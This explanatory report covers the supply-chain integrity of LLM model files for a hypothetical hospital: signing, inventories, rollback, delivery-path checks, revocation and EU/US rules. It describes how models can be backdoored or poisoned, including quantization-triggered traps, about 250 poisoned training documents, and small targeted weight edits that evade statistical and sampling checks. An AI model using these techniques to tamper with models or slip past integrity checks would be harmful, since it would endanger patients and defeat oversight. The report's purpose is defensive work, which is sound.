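The last row is debatable, because a matching digest means the files are the approved ones, and refusing them stops the letters for no obvious gain. But if the loader skips the signature check whenever the signature file is missing, an attacker can disable that check by deleting the file. It would be better to keep the rule strict and have the hospital sign any approved file that its maker didn't, as it did with the laptop copy in January.

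### Rollback

Putting version 9 back is a *rollback attack*, in which someone replaces the current release with an older, genuinely signed one that has a known fault.

Kliukovkin points out that the same trick works with a different model from the same signer. The data team might sign an adapter that summarises notes for researchers and deliberately leaves out names and doses. If the loader checks only the signer, an attacker can move that adapter into the letter-writing folder and the loader will accept it. An attacker can also easily rename the folder, so the loader has to read the model's name from inside the signed statement. Kliukovkin's rule therefore includes the name and, "where available", the version. If the statement doesn't include a version, the digest in the inventory is the only reliable way to tell version 9 from version 14.

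A digest stored beside the model doesn't prevent rollback, because an attacker can restore the old digest along with the old model. Dhekne (2026) tested this in *Modelstamp* with a Python library that saves a digest next to each model. The library can also protect the digest with a secret key shared by the person saving the model and the person loading it. An old model with its old digest still passed, as Dhekne expected, because both had once been genuine. Dhekne's suggested remedies include a trusted record of the current version, a counter that only goes up, and timestamps from a trusted authority.

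An inventory is a trusted record of this kind, and it is more flexible than a counter. If version 15 writes worse letters, the hospital will want to go back to version 14. A counter would block this until somebody signed the old adapter again under a new number. With an inventory, the clinical safety officer can approve version 14 again, and the record will show who did it.

An attacker can also roll back the inventory. If they restore last spring's signed copy, in which version 9 is still approved, the adapter will pass every check. The hospital should number each edition of the inventory and give it an expiry date, and loaders should reject any edition older than the last one they accepted.

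### What an admission check can see

Suppose the hospital's server runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts and manages containers in groups called pods. Before Kubernetes creates a pod, it can run an *admission check*, which reads the request and can reject it. This is a convenient place for a rule because the hospital can write it once for every team, and a rejected model never occupies a GPU, the processor that runs it. But the check reads only the request, and the model may not be on the server yet.

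Whether checking the request is enough depends on how the model reaches the server. Kliukovkin studied this in July 2026 using KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes. KServe had three delivery paths, and its maintainers were reviewing a fourth. He timed the existing three with artefacts of up to 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Can an admission check tie the request to the delivered bytes? | First start, 140 GB | Later start on the same machine |
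|---|---|---|---|---|
| A container image that runs in a helper container beside the server | Container software | Yes | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
| A container image that Kubernetes mounts as a read-only folder | Container software | Yes | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
| A container image that KServe's startup program downloads | KServe | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Loose files from cloud storage or a model hub | KServe | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

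On the first two paths, if the request identifies the image by its digest, the container software fetches exactly that image. The "yes" doesn't apply if the request uses a mutable name instead. On the second path, the tools that check container images also need extra configuration to find the model's image in the request.

On the other two paths, KServe's startup program downloads the model after the admission check has finished. The check could look up the current digest for the model's name and approve that, but the name might refer to different files by the time the download starts. This is the same kind of gap as in the Diffusers flaw, and it could last for minutes if the pod has to wait for a free GPU. The check could also write the expected digest into the request, which helps, but some program still has to compare that digest with the bytes that arrive.

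The third path shows that an unapproved model can load even when models are packed into container images, if the software that fetches the image isn't restricted to what the admission check approved.

The first two paths make the check easier, and they would also save the hospital time if it often restarts its servers. The first start is slow because the container software writes the image to disk and then unpacks it, but later starts reuse the stored copy. With loose files, each new pod downloads everything again, so at 140 gigabytes a later start took 208 times as long as with the read-only folder.

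Kliukovkin developed the second and third paths, so he has a stake in the results, though he published the test program and the raw data. He ran all the tests on one machine with nearby storage, using artefacts that were mostly random data with a tiny working model inside. The differences between paths are therefore more informative than the exact times.

Loose files are still the usual way to deliver models, according to Kliukovkin, and some platforms are making that route easier. Red Hat's *New features and enhancements* describes how staff can deploy public Hugging Face models straight from a catalogue in OpenShift AI 3.3, Red Hat's platform for running AI on Kubernetes. It says they can "bypass manual staging" to speed up experiments. This is convenient, but it also removes the step at which someone at the hospital would have checked the model.

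### Hashing during the download

The check for loose files has to run where they arrive. In RFC 5789, Kliukovkin has proposed adding it to KServe's startup program, which would check the download against an expected digest, a signature policy or both before passing the files to the model server.

The cost of hashing a huge file depends on when the program does it, so he timed two methods.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
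|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash each part as it arrives | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download, then hash in a separate pass | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time at both sizes. (At 140 gigabytes it was slightly faster than not hashing, which can only be noise.) The separate pass added almost 20 minutes at 140 gigabytes, because the program had to read the whole file from disk again. The slowdown was smaller at 14 gigabytes because the machine had 32 gigabytes of RAM and could keep much of the file in memory.

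These results depend on the hardware. The large download ran at about 63 megabytes per second, and Dhekne's library, on a different machine, verified files at roughly 325 megabytes per second, so hashing could keep up. If the hospital's internal network delivered a gigabyte per second, hashing at Dhekne's speed would become the bottleneck, and the program would need to hash several parts at once. The 53.4% penalty also reflects a slow disk. At the disk's limit of 125 MiB (131 megabytes) per second, reading 140 gigabytes takes about 18 minutes. A faster disk would shorten that time.

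Kliukovkin timed only the hashing, not signature verification. The time verification adds shouldn't grow with the size of the model, because the signature covers a short manifest. The computation is also quick. Gan and Ghodsi, whose system the next part describes, verified the signatures of 128 data sources in 128 milliseconds on a GPU. Contacting Sigstore's online services could take longer, and those services may be unreachable. The hospital could avoid this by checking the publisher's signature once, when the model arrives. Its servers would then check only the hospital's own signature, for which they need just a public key.

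The proposal was still under review at KServe in July 2026, and there seems to have been no public decision since. The proposal also has gaps that matter to the hospital. It doesn't yet handle changing revisions on Hugging Face well, and it leaves the third delivery path for later. Copying an approved model into the hospital's own storage first would avoid the revision problem.

A more limited tool, Sigstore's model validation operator, already adds a verification step to a pod before the main program starts. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start. Sigstore describes the operator as alpha software. It acts only on pods that carry a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so someone can run an unapproved model by leaving the label off. An admission rule that rejects every unlabelled model server would prevent this. Admission checks suit this task because they can detect whether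 a request includes verification even when they can't inspect the model.

The operator also allows only one verification rule per namespace, a named section of a Kubernetes system. That rule specifies a signer and a path, and Kliukovkin notes that the operator cannot require a particular digest. By itself, it would therefore accept version 9 of the adapter.

The ward laptops don't run Kubernetes, so none of this helps them. Their check has to be in the program that opens the GGUF file, or in a small launcher that doctors use to start that program. The hospital would also have to stop staff from opening the file another way, or the doctor with the favourite chatbot model would skip the launcher.

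### Checking the weights in GPU memory

A check during download can't detect a change someone makes to the file on the server's disk a week later. Running the check later leaves fewer chances to change the file afterwards. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to check the weights once they have reached the GPU's memory.

Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU, so the digest covers the copy that the GPU will use. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the results in pairs until one digest remains. Sentry also works when the server sends weights directly from storage to the GPU, a shortcut that ordinary hashing on the main processor would prevent.

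Sentry's fastest version was up to 269 times faster than hashing on the main processor, measured on GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. With the more common SHA-256, the gain on the same GPU was at most about 30 times, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. On a data-centre GPU, the SHA-256 gain reached about 52 times. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion weights, so it is still unclear how well the method would handle a model with 70 billion weights spread over several GPUs. Sentry currently supports only NVIDIA GPUs.

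The hospital might gain less than these figures suggest. If its server downloads the model at every start, it can already hash the model during the download with almost no added delay. Sentry would be more useful on a server that often reloads weights from fast local storage, where hashing could be a noticeable part of the wait.

Checking this late has its own problems. If the weights are in a pickle file, any malicious instructions in it will have run before the weights reach the GPU. Dhekne's library therefore does its checks before opening the file. Sentry's GPU hashing also doesn't cover the tokenizer or chat template, so they need a separate check. Sentry's combined digest differs from an ordinary digest of the file, so the hospital would have to record both in its inventory.

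Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running the check is secure. An attacker who controls the server can remove the check, wherever it runs.

### Files that change after the check

Suppose the startup program verifies the adapter and writes "passed" in the log. An attacker who can write to the folder then replaces the adapter before the model server opens the file by name. The server loads the replacement, although the log correctly records that the original passed.

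*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) compares two ways to ensure that the model loaded is the one that was checked. The loader can read the file into memory once, check those bytes, and build the model from them without reopening the file. Alternatively, the file can be stored in a read-only image so nobody can replace it between the check and the load. The read-only image is probably more practical for a very large model, because the other method needs enough memory to hold the verified bytes while the loader builds the model.

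Li and colleagues built a system with both protections for a private adapter on a small model with 0.6 billion weights, running in a hardware-protected part of a cloud server. Across 400 test dialogues, it produced exactly the same tokens as an ordinary program in the same environment and took about 0.9% longer. That figure covers the whole service, so it doesn't isolate the time added by safer loading, but it suggests that safer loading needn't add much.

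Li and colleagues also raise a problem that file checks can miss. Software multiplies an adapter's contribution by a scale setting before adding it to the base model. If someone sets the scale to zero, the server still loads the approved adapter and its digest matches, but the adapter has no effect. The letters would then come from the base model alone, which the clinicians never tested. The hospital should record the scale in the inventory, and the manifest should include the file that sets it.

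Kliukovkin's proposal reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the chance that model files change between the check and the load. The model server has read-only access to the folder, but another container in the same pod or an administrator with access to the pod might be able to write to it. If the model server crashes and restarts within the same pod, it reads the files again without a new check. As future work, he suggests repeating the check while the model is running.

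For templates, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* proposes a filter that hashes the template each time the system uses it and compares the result with an approved reference. The filter ignores differences in spacing and removes HTML comments before comparing. An attacker could hide an instruction in one of those comments, so the hospital would have to make sure that the model never receives them either. If the template doesn't match, the system falls back to a neutral one. This keeps the assistant running, but a template that doesn't suit the model can make its answers much worse, so for discharge letters it would be safer to stop the assistant.

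### Refuse or warn?

Kliukovkin's proposal has two modes. In enforce mode, the pod doesn't start if verification fails for any reason, including a missing signature, an unreachable trust service, or a crash in the verifier. In warn mode, the pod starts and KServe reports the problem. Kliukovkin regards warn mode as a temporary setting for organisations with many existing models, and says it doesn't guarantee integrity.

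For the first few weeks, warnings are useful because they show the hospital which models the strict rule would block, so staff can add missing inventory entries before a doctor finds an assistant that won't start. After that, the hospital should refuse to load models that fail the check, because a warning about a tampered model arrives when the model is already writing letters, and the person who reads the warnings may not be at work until Monday.

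Dhekne's library refuses to load a model whose digest is wrong, but by default it only warns if the Python version or a relevant software package has changed since the model was saved. That default is sensible because most software updates are harmless. However, the hospital should refuse to load any model using software versions with known security flaws, such as an old GGUF reader.

Failing closed also lets attackers cause an outage. Someone who can write to the storage can change one byte of the adapter, and no new pod will start. Kliukovkin accepts this as the right trade-off. It probably is for the hospital, since doctors can write letters by hand for a day, while a letter with the wrong dose could injure someone. It might not be for a system that staff can't work without. Pods that are already running would continue, since the check runs only when a pod starts. A second approved copy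 in storage that the attacker can't reach would let the hospital recover quickly.

Ordinary faults, such as an incomplete copy, will also cause refusals. Suppose each of the 23 ward laptops starts its model once on each of 250 working days, and one start in a thousand fails the check because of such a fault. That makes about six refusals in 5,750 starts a year, which staff can investigate. If one start in fifty failed, there would be 115 refusals a year, and someone would soon look for a way to turn the check off.

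The hospital should also test that the check blocks unapproved models. Kliukovkin fixed two faults in KServe's test system that could have let it report success before the software under test had fully started. The hospital can test its check simply by putting a harmless altered model in the folder every month and confirming that it doesn't load.

### Emergency exceptions

The check will eventually block a model that somebody urgently needs. If the only way to load it is to turn off verification, staff will do so, and verification may stay off.

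A safer exception is a temporary inventory entry that approves one exact digest for one use, records who authorised it, and expires within hours. The loader would still apply the rule to everything else. The people who need the model shouldn't be able to create such an entry alone. Kliukovkin similarly argues that in KServe, only administrators of the whole system should be able to relax the rule for one team. Otherwise, a careless team could weaken its own protection without anyone noticing.

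Whether staff can get an exception should depend on why the model was refused. If the signature file is missing but the digest matches the inventory, the files are the approved ones and a short exception carries little risk. If a new version hasn't finished its approval, the clinical safety officer can judge whether the need justifies using it early. If the digest is wrong, nobody at the hospital knows what the file will do, so managers should not be able to approve an exception. Staff should instead load the last approved version from the second copy, or write the letters themselves until someone restores the model.

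## What does signing fail to prevent?

Even if every loader at the hospital checks signatures and refuses any model that fails, harmful models can still get through. An old release with a known fault has a genuine signature, which is one reason the loader also needs the inventory. The harm may also be in an unsigned file, or it may have been in the model before anyone signed it.

### Files outside the signature

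Most LLM applications have a *wrapper*, ordinary code that builds each prompt and edits each answer before the user sees it. The hospital's wrapper might add a letterhead and a phone number for questions. Staff often want to change these details, so the hospital may be tempted to leave the wrapper and its settings file unsigned, like the chat template that the data team edited every week.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested harmless changes, such as a visible banner in each answer, on fifteen models by altering only the wrapper and settings. With no defence, the change appeared in 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. When the signature covered the weights and containers but not the altered files, the change still appeared in 73% to 82% of answers.

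The drop is odd, because a signature can't detect changes to a file it doesn't cover. The paper attributes figures below 100% to the way programs displayed, parsed and filtered the answers, and its summary of defences lists partial signing as failing to block the change. The figures are therefore good evidence that partial signing fails, but they don't show that it removes a fifth of the risk.

Automated quality tests might not help much either. On five of the seven benchmarks, scores moved by less than one percentage point because the scoring programs checked only for the answer and ignored the inserted text. A clinician reading a whole letter would notice a banner but could much more easily miss a reworded warning or a reordered list of treatments.

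The researchers argued from how signatures work, without measuring it, that signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack. This holds as long as the loader expects the right signer. A stranger who uploads a copy of the model with a changed wrapper can also sign the whole bundle, and so could the owner of the malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face.

Signing everything needn't slow the hospital down. Dhekne's library would take about 50 seconds to hash a 16-gigabyte model, so the data team could sign again after every edit. Wards could keep the details they want to change themselves in a separate file, which the wrapper adds after the model has finished so that the model never reads them.

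The paper also proposes recording the wrapper's digest with every answer. This log doesn't prevent anything, but if a patient received a letter with the wrong dose, investigators could see which wrapper had handled the letter.

### Copies made after signing

The ward laptops run a 4-bit copy of the hospital's base model, Corvid-8B (a fictional example), downloaded from a hub account called quantworks. Rounding the weights changes the file's digest, even when done honestly, so the developer's signature can't verify this copy. Quantworks could sign the copy itself, but it could also put a valid signature on a sabotaged one.

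To check whether quantworks converted the weights honestly, someone has to repeat the conversion and see whether it produces the same file. This can work on a large scale for ordinary software. According to Liu and Tsai, rebuild tests produce identical files for over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

Repeating a conversion requires everything that affects the result. If *T* is the conversion and *Q* the quantised copy, then

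*Q* = *T*(*W*, *r*, *C*, *M*, *E*)

where

- *W* is the 16-bit file that the converter started from.
- *r* is the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor (a block of the model's numbers).
- *C* is a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text.
- *M* is the tokenizer, template and other parts that aren't weights.
- *E* is the environment, meaning the version of the conversion software, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings.

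Liu and Tsai checked how much of this information publishers disclose. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, dropped two that had no weights, and examined one file from each of the remaining 198. None recorded enough to be rebuilt under their protocol.

GGUF has no field for the environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model pages as well. Nineteen listed the software version, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting. The other inputs were easier to find, and a verifier could obtain both the source weights and any calibration file for up to 148 of the repositories.

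Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files anyway. They chose four repositories that published their 16-bit weights and calibration files, and took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. They compared only the weights, because the software writes a local file path into the metadata.

| Information used | 4-bit files that matched | 8-bit files that matched |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher disclosed | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
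| The same plus two missing settings, on an x86 processor | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The same plus two missing settings, on an arm64 processor | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

(Most PCs and servers have x86 processors, while recent Apple laptops use arm64.)

One setting missing from the model pages was the recipe, which specifies the precision of each tensor. The pages named a standard type of 4-bit file, but for three of the models the publisher had stored some tensors at a different precision. Anyone can read the precisions from the finished file, so a verifier can recover the recipe.

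The other was *floating-point contraction*, which determines whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.0055. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61, and adding 0.0055 gives 5.6155, which rounds to 5.62. If it rounds only at the end, 5.6143 becomes 5.61. Such differences can change the stored weights. The x86 software already had contraction off, so on that processor only the recipe made the difference.

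The file that never matched came from an older version of the software, built for a kind of processor that Liu and Tsai couldn't identify. The two extra failures on arm64 were trivial, because one tensor in each file stored zeros in a different form with the same numerical value.

The result of zero out of 198 therefore means publishers don't record enough for a stranger to repeat the conversion without guessing. It doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the files or that nobody could rebuild them. The trial rebuilt the examined file from three of the 198 repositories, failed with a fourth, and didn't cover the other 194.

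The seven matches out of eight aren't a good estimate for the rest either, because all four repositories belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most. The 198 came from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai could also rebuild the same publisher's copy of an IBM Granite model once they had the recipe, which suggests the method isn't limited to one family of models.

A match shows only that the copy is a faithful conversion of the converter's own 16-bit file. The hospital would still need to link that file to the developer's release. Liu and Tsai made that link for the one repository they tried.

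### What converters would have to publish

Liu and Tsai want the converter to sign a list of all the inputs, so independent parties can rebuild the file and post their results in a public log. The hospital could then rely on those results without rebuilding the file itself.

The calibration file has to be included. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text and software, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The entries typically differed by about 0.006%, but using the new file changed 141 of the copy's 335 tensors.

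They also want the software to turn contraction off by default. This barely affected quality in their test. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, within the margin of error. The proposal was still open in September 2026.

Accepting a rebuilt copy that is nearly the same lets an attacker hide edits in the difference. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million small scattered edits could pass as ordinary variation between machines. Edits aimed at a single token changed the model's next word in two of three attempts without triggering any of the statistical tests.

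Rebuilding only a random sample has a similar weakness. If a copy has *N* blocks, an attacker changed *m* of them, and a verifier checks *k*, the chance of catching the change is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If the attacker changed 100 blocks, the verifier would have to check roughly 800,000 for a 95% chance of finding a changed one. If the attacker changed only one, the same chance would require checking 95% of the file.

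For now, the hospital's best option is probably still to quantise the signed base model itself, and then to sign the result.

### Models that were harmful before anyone signed them

Even then, the base model could have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai describe an earlier attack in which someone prepares 16-bit weights that behave normally until a user quantises them. The hospital would create the harmful copy on its own machine through an honest conversion, then sign it. Rebuilding the copy would not expose the attack, because the two copies would match exactly.

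*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites a reported success rate of 88.7% for an attack of this kind. The attack may be harder to carry out than that suggests, since Liu and Tsai briefly ran the published attack code on a small model and couldn't get it to work. The hospital should still test the 4-bit file that doctors will use, because tests on the 16-bit original could miss the trap.

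An attacker can also poison the training data. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. In Sharif's example of a training set with 15 million documents, that would be one in 60,000. Sharif says this number is enough for models of any size, but tests on a limited set of models can't establish that.

A signed list of the training documents would include those 250 along with the rest. But if researchers later discover that a certain document is poisoned, the developer can use the list to prove whether that document was in the training set without revealing the others. The hospital could then search its inventory for models trained on that set.

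### Hardware evidence about how a model was made

A dishonest publisher can lie about how it trained or tested a model and sign the false claim. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that such claims are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe. They propose a gate that checks the evidence for each claim before a model enters a trusted environment. They outline how to evaluate the gate but don't report results.

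Some of the evidence can come from hardware. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that keeps other programs out and can sign a statement about the program running inside it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses one to record how a model was made.

If the hospital paid a cloud company to train its adapter, Atlas would work roughly like this:

1. A program computes the digests of the base model and the old letters.
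2. The training runs inside the protected environment.
3. The program computes the adapter's digest and signs a record of the inputs, the software and the result, using a key generated by the hardware.
4. The record includes the digests of earlier records for the same inputs, which links them in a chain.
5. The record goes into a transparency log.

The hospital can then check the signatures and digests, confirm that the expected software ran, and follow the chain back as far as it likes. These checks would reveal if the cloud company had skipped part of the training or replaced the adapter afterwards. But if someone at the hospital had put false letters in the training folder, the checks would still pass, because the hardware would accurately record that the training used that folder.

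Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that the hardware Atlas relies on has no known flaws and that the people who run the log and the checks are honest. They exclude physical attacks, as well as side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from signs such as timing or power use. A cloud employee who can open the server might therefore defeat Atlas.

In preliminary tests on fine-tuning small models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues say that hardware support for GPUs is still a problem. Since LLM training depends on GPUs, the overhead of using Atlas for a large model is uncertain.

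Sharif proposes a longer chain of linked records for the training data, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and each answer. The deployment record can include a statement from the hardware. With signed answers, the hospital could show which model produced a particular letter.

The record for a quantised copy is weaker. It lists the rounding error in each layer, and verifiers should reject a copy whose errors are too large. However, Liu and Tsai's targeted edits were small enough to evade this kind of check. The record also contains the conversion tool's digest, which identifies the tool but doesn't include instructions for rebuilding it on another machine.

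Sharif's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF hasn't adopted it. The March 2026 version expired on 2 October, though Liu and Tsai cite a newer one from August. A supplier that claims to follow "the IETF standard" for model records would be misdescribing the draft.

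### Stolen keys and revocation

If someone steals a publisher's signing key, the publisher has to revoke it, which means telling verifiers to stop trusting it.

OpenAI replaced the certificates for its Mac apps twice in 2026. The first replacement came after it downloaded a compromised version of Axios, a popular software library, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach* (2026). The second followed an attack on another library, TanStack. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Urges macOS Users to Update After TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised two employees' devices and took credentials from code repositories the employees could access.

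OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no unexpected signing with the old certificates. OpenAI arranged for platform providers to stop approving new software under them and scheduled their full revocation for 12 June 2026. From then on, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificate.

Apple can refuse to approve an app, and every Mac can check an app when it starts. No such system covers models, so revoking a model publisher's key has no effect at a hospital that uses the model until the hospital's own loaders receive the revocation.

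Revocation also has to distinguish good signatures from bad ones. Suppose someone steals the data team's key on 1 September and the team finds out on 20 September. Between those dates, the team signs one release and the thief signs another.

| Adapter release | Signed on | Signed by | If the hospital revokes the key from 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 July | Data team | Still valid |
| 15 | 8 September | Data team | Rejected until the team checks it and signs it with a new key |
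| 16 | 12 September | Thief | Rejected |

This works only if someone other than the key holder recorded the signing times, for example in a transparency log. Otherwise the thief could backdate a signature to July, and the hospital would have to reject everything the old key had signed. If the hospital doesn't know when the key was stolen, it should use the earliest plausible date.

With exact digests in the inventory, the loader would have rejected release 16 from the start because nobody had approved it. If the hospital had instead approved every future release that the data team signed, the thief's adapter could have run for eight days. Approving releases in advance saves work but makes the signing key much more useful to a thief.

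*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports two related problems in a signing system for LLMs that use outside tools. A few keys signed too many of the files, so stealing one would expose many files, and revocations took time to reach every part of the system.

At the hospital, a ward laptop that has been off for two weeks will have an old list of revoked keys, so it could accept a model signed with a recently stolen key. If the list had an expiry date, the laptop would have to fetch a new one before loading a model. This could briefly delay a doctor, but it would limit how long a stolen key works.

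It is better to prevent key theft. Sharif recommends keeping a provider's most important key, the root key, in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the attached computer may still be able to request signatures, but can't take the key. Sharif also recommends requiring several people for important operations with the root key, since anyone who obtained it could forge the entire chain of records. The draft describes revocation only for the short-lived keys that sign answers, so an organisation that adopted it would have to write its own procedure for the more important keys.

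### Signing doesn't keep a model secret

If someone steals the hospital's adapter, they can load it with their own software, which doesn't have to check signatures. The hospital trained the adapter on old letters, so it might reproduce details about patients. A valid signature would not protect those patients, and might even reassure a buyer that the stolen copy was genuine.

The hospital needs other controls to keep the adapter secret:

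- Access control limits who can read the file. Most people who use the letter-writing assistant need only its answers.
- Encryption makes a copied file useless without the decryption key, provided that the hospital stores the key somewhere else.
- Releasing the key only to verified machines protects against someone who copies the file and runs it on another computer.

To keep a thief from decrypting a stolen adapter, the server starts the approved software in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a statement identifying that software. A key service compares the statement with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key into the protected environment, where the server decrypts the adapter. A thief's computer can't produce the right statement, so it never receives the key.

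The list of approved software has to be accurate, so the hospital can also use its inventory to maintain that list. An approved server with a security flaw would still receive the key. The ward laptops may not have suitable hardware, so the hospital might keep its most sensitive models on the server.

If Atlas encrypts a model before signing it, the signature covers the encrypted file. The hospital would then need a new signature if it later encrypted the model with a different key. It could also record the digest of the decrypted model, which doesn't change with the key, and check that digest just before loading the model.

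The performance overhead may be acceptable. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an experiment in which it was less than 10% for LLMs such as Llama 2 running in two kinds of Intel environment, but that result doesn't establish the overhead for a large model on GPUs.

None of these controls, including signing and encryption, stops someone from copying a model's abilities by asking it questions. Sharif describes a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract abilities from a leading model without needing its weights. Limiting access and watching for unusual use could make this kind of copying harder.

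### The objection about false assurance

Signing could do harm if people misunderstand it. A doctor who sees "verified" may assume that somebody has checked the model for medical errors, and a manager may decide that a signed model needs less testing. The results on partial signing support part of this concern, because the weights passed their check while the wrapper changed most of the answers. There seems to be no study of whether signatures make staff less careful, but the effect is plausible.

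Signing still reduces the number of people the hospital has to trust. For the laptop copy, the table lists who could change the letters without making a signature check fail, assuming the signature covers every file and the hospital obtained the public keys safely.

| Who might change the model | No signature | Quantworks signs the copy | The hospital quantises the signed base model and signs the copy |
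|---|---|---|---|
| Corvid's developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantworks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone who controls the model hub | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who can write to the IT department's shared folder | Yes | No | No |
| Someone who steals a signing key and can deliver a file | No key needed | Yes, with quantworks' key | Yes, with the developer's or the hospital's key |
| Whoever sets the loader's rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

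Excluding everyone who can write to a shared folder is a large improvement, because a hospital may not know who they are. The remaining parties are fewer and easier to identify, so the hospital can focus on them by testing the developer's model, guarding its own key and requiring two people for any change to the loader's rules.

The reply is stronger than the objection as long as signing doesn't replace testing. The hospital can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by avoiding the word "verified". It could instead use the launcher on the ward laptops to tell doctors that the file hasn't changed since the hospital signed it, that the clinical safety officer approved it for first drafts of discharge letters, and that a doctor must check every letter.

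## Which laws and sector rules require inventories or signing?

As of December 2026, none of the rules in the table requires anyone to sign model weights or to check a signature before loading them, so when the hospital's launcher blocks a model, it is enforcing the hospital's own policy. Several of the rules do require suppliers to list the software in their products, and a few call for something close to an inventory.

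Some of these rules are law, while others are guidance that an organisation can ignore without a fine. But guidance can become an obligation, because it often ends up in contracts, insurance questionnaires and purchasing rules, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). For example, if a hospital puts the G7's voluntary elements into a contract, the supplier has to provide them.

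| Rule | Who it applies to | What it asks for | Start date | Binding? | Does it name models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | A software bill of materials | 11 December 2027 | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that provide them | Technical documentation and suitable cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes | Yes, as parts of a system |
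| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Documentation of the model | 2 August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| US medical device law, section 524B | Companies seeking to sell connected devices | A software bill of materials | March 2023 | Yes | No |
| US connected vehicle rule | Car makers and importers of connectivity hardware | Evidence of supply chain checks | 17 March 2025 | Yes | No |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Describes an inventory as common practice | 17 April 2026 | No | Yes, but not generative AI |
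| US framework for bank examiners | Examiners of national banks | Points to consider about a bank's AI | 4 November 2026 | No | Yes, mainly generative AI |
| G7 minimum elements | Anyone who wants to use them | A bill of materials for AI | May 2026 | No | Yes |

### The EU's bill-of-materials duty

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. CISA notes that manufacturers will have to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. According to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the software company noze, the bill must be machine-readable and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, but manufacturers can choose any commonly used format.

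Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* stresses that this matters for products already on the market. If attackers start exploiting a flaw in a GGUF reader, a manufacturer needs to know which of its products contain that reader, so it has a reason to write the list before 2027.

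A bill of materials that meets only the "top-level" minimum could leave out a lot. If a company sells a letter-writing program built on Corvid-8B, the hospital's fictional base model, its bill might list the software that runs the model but not the libraries underneath. The Act doesn't name models, and lawyers could argue about whether a file of weights counts as software. The hospital also might not see the bill, because technical documentation is mainly for regulators, so it should ask for a copy in the contract.

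The Act also exempts medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. If quantworks, which made the hospital's laptop copy, is a hobbyist giving models away, it probably won't have to list anything.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* page gives 27 July 2026 as the date of the first official guidance and lists the first technical standard for the third quarter of 2026. Later standards could settle how manufacturers should treat models.

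### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act sets stricter rules for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some systems in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The cybersecurity article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's protective measures must suit the risks and, where appropriate, address model poisoning, which the article describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. Tampering with Corvid-8B before the data team trained its adapter would be an example.

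The article doesn't mention signatures, digests or inventories. A provider could use all three to comply, and a regulator might reasonably ask why a provider had never checked the digest of the model it downloaded. But the provider could argue that other measures were enough.

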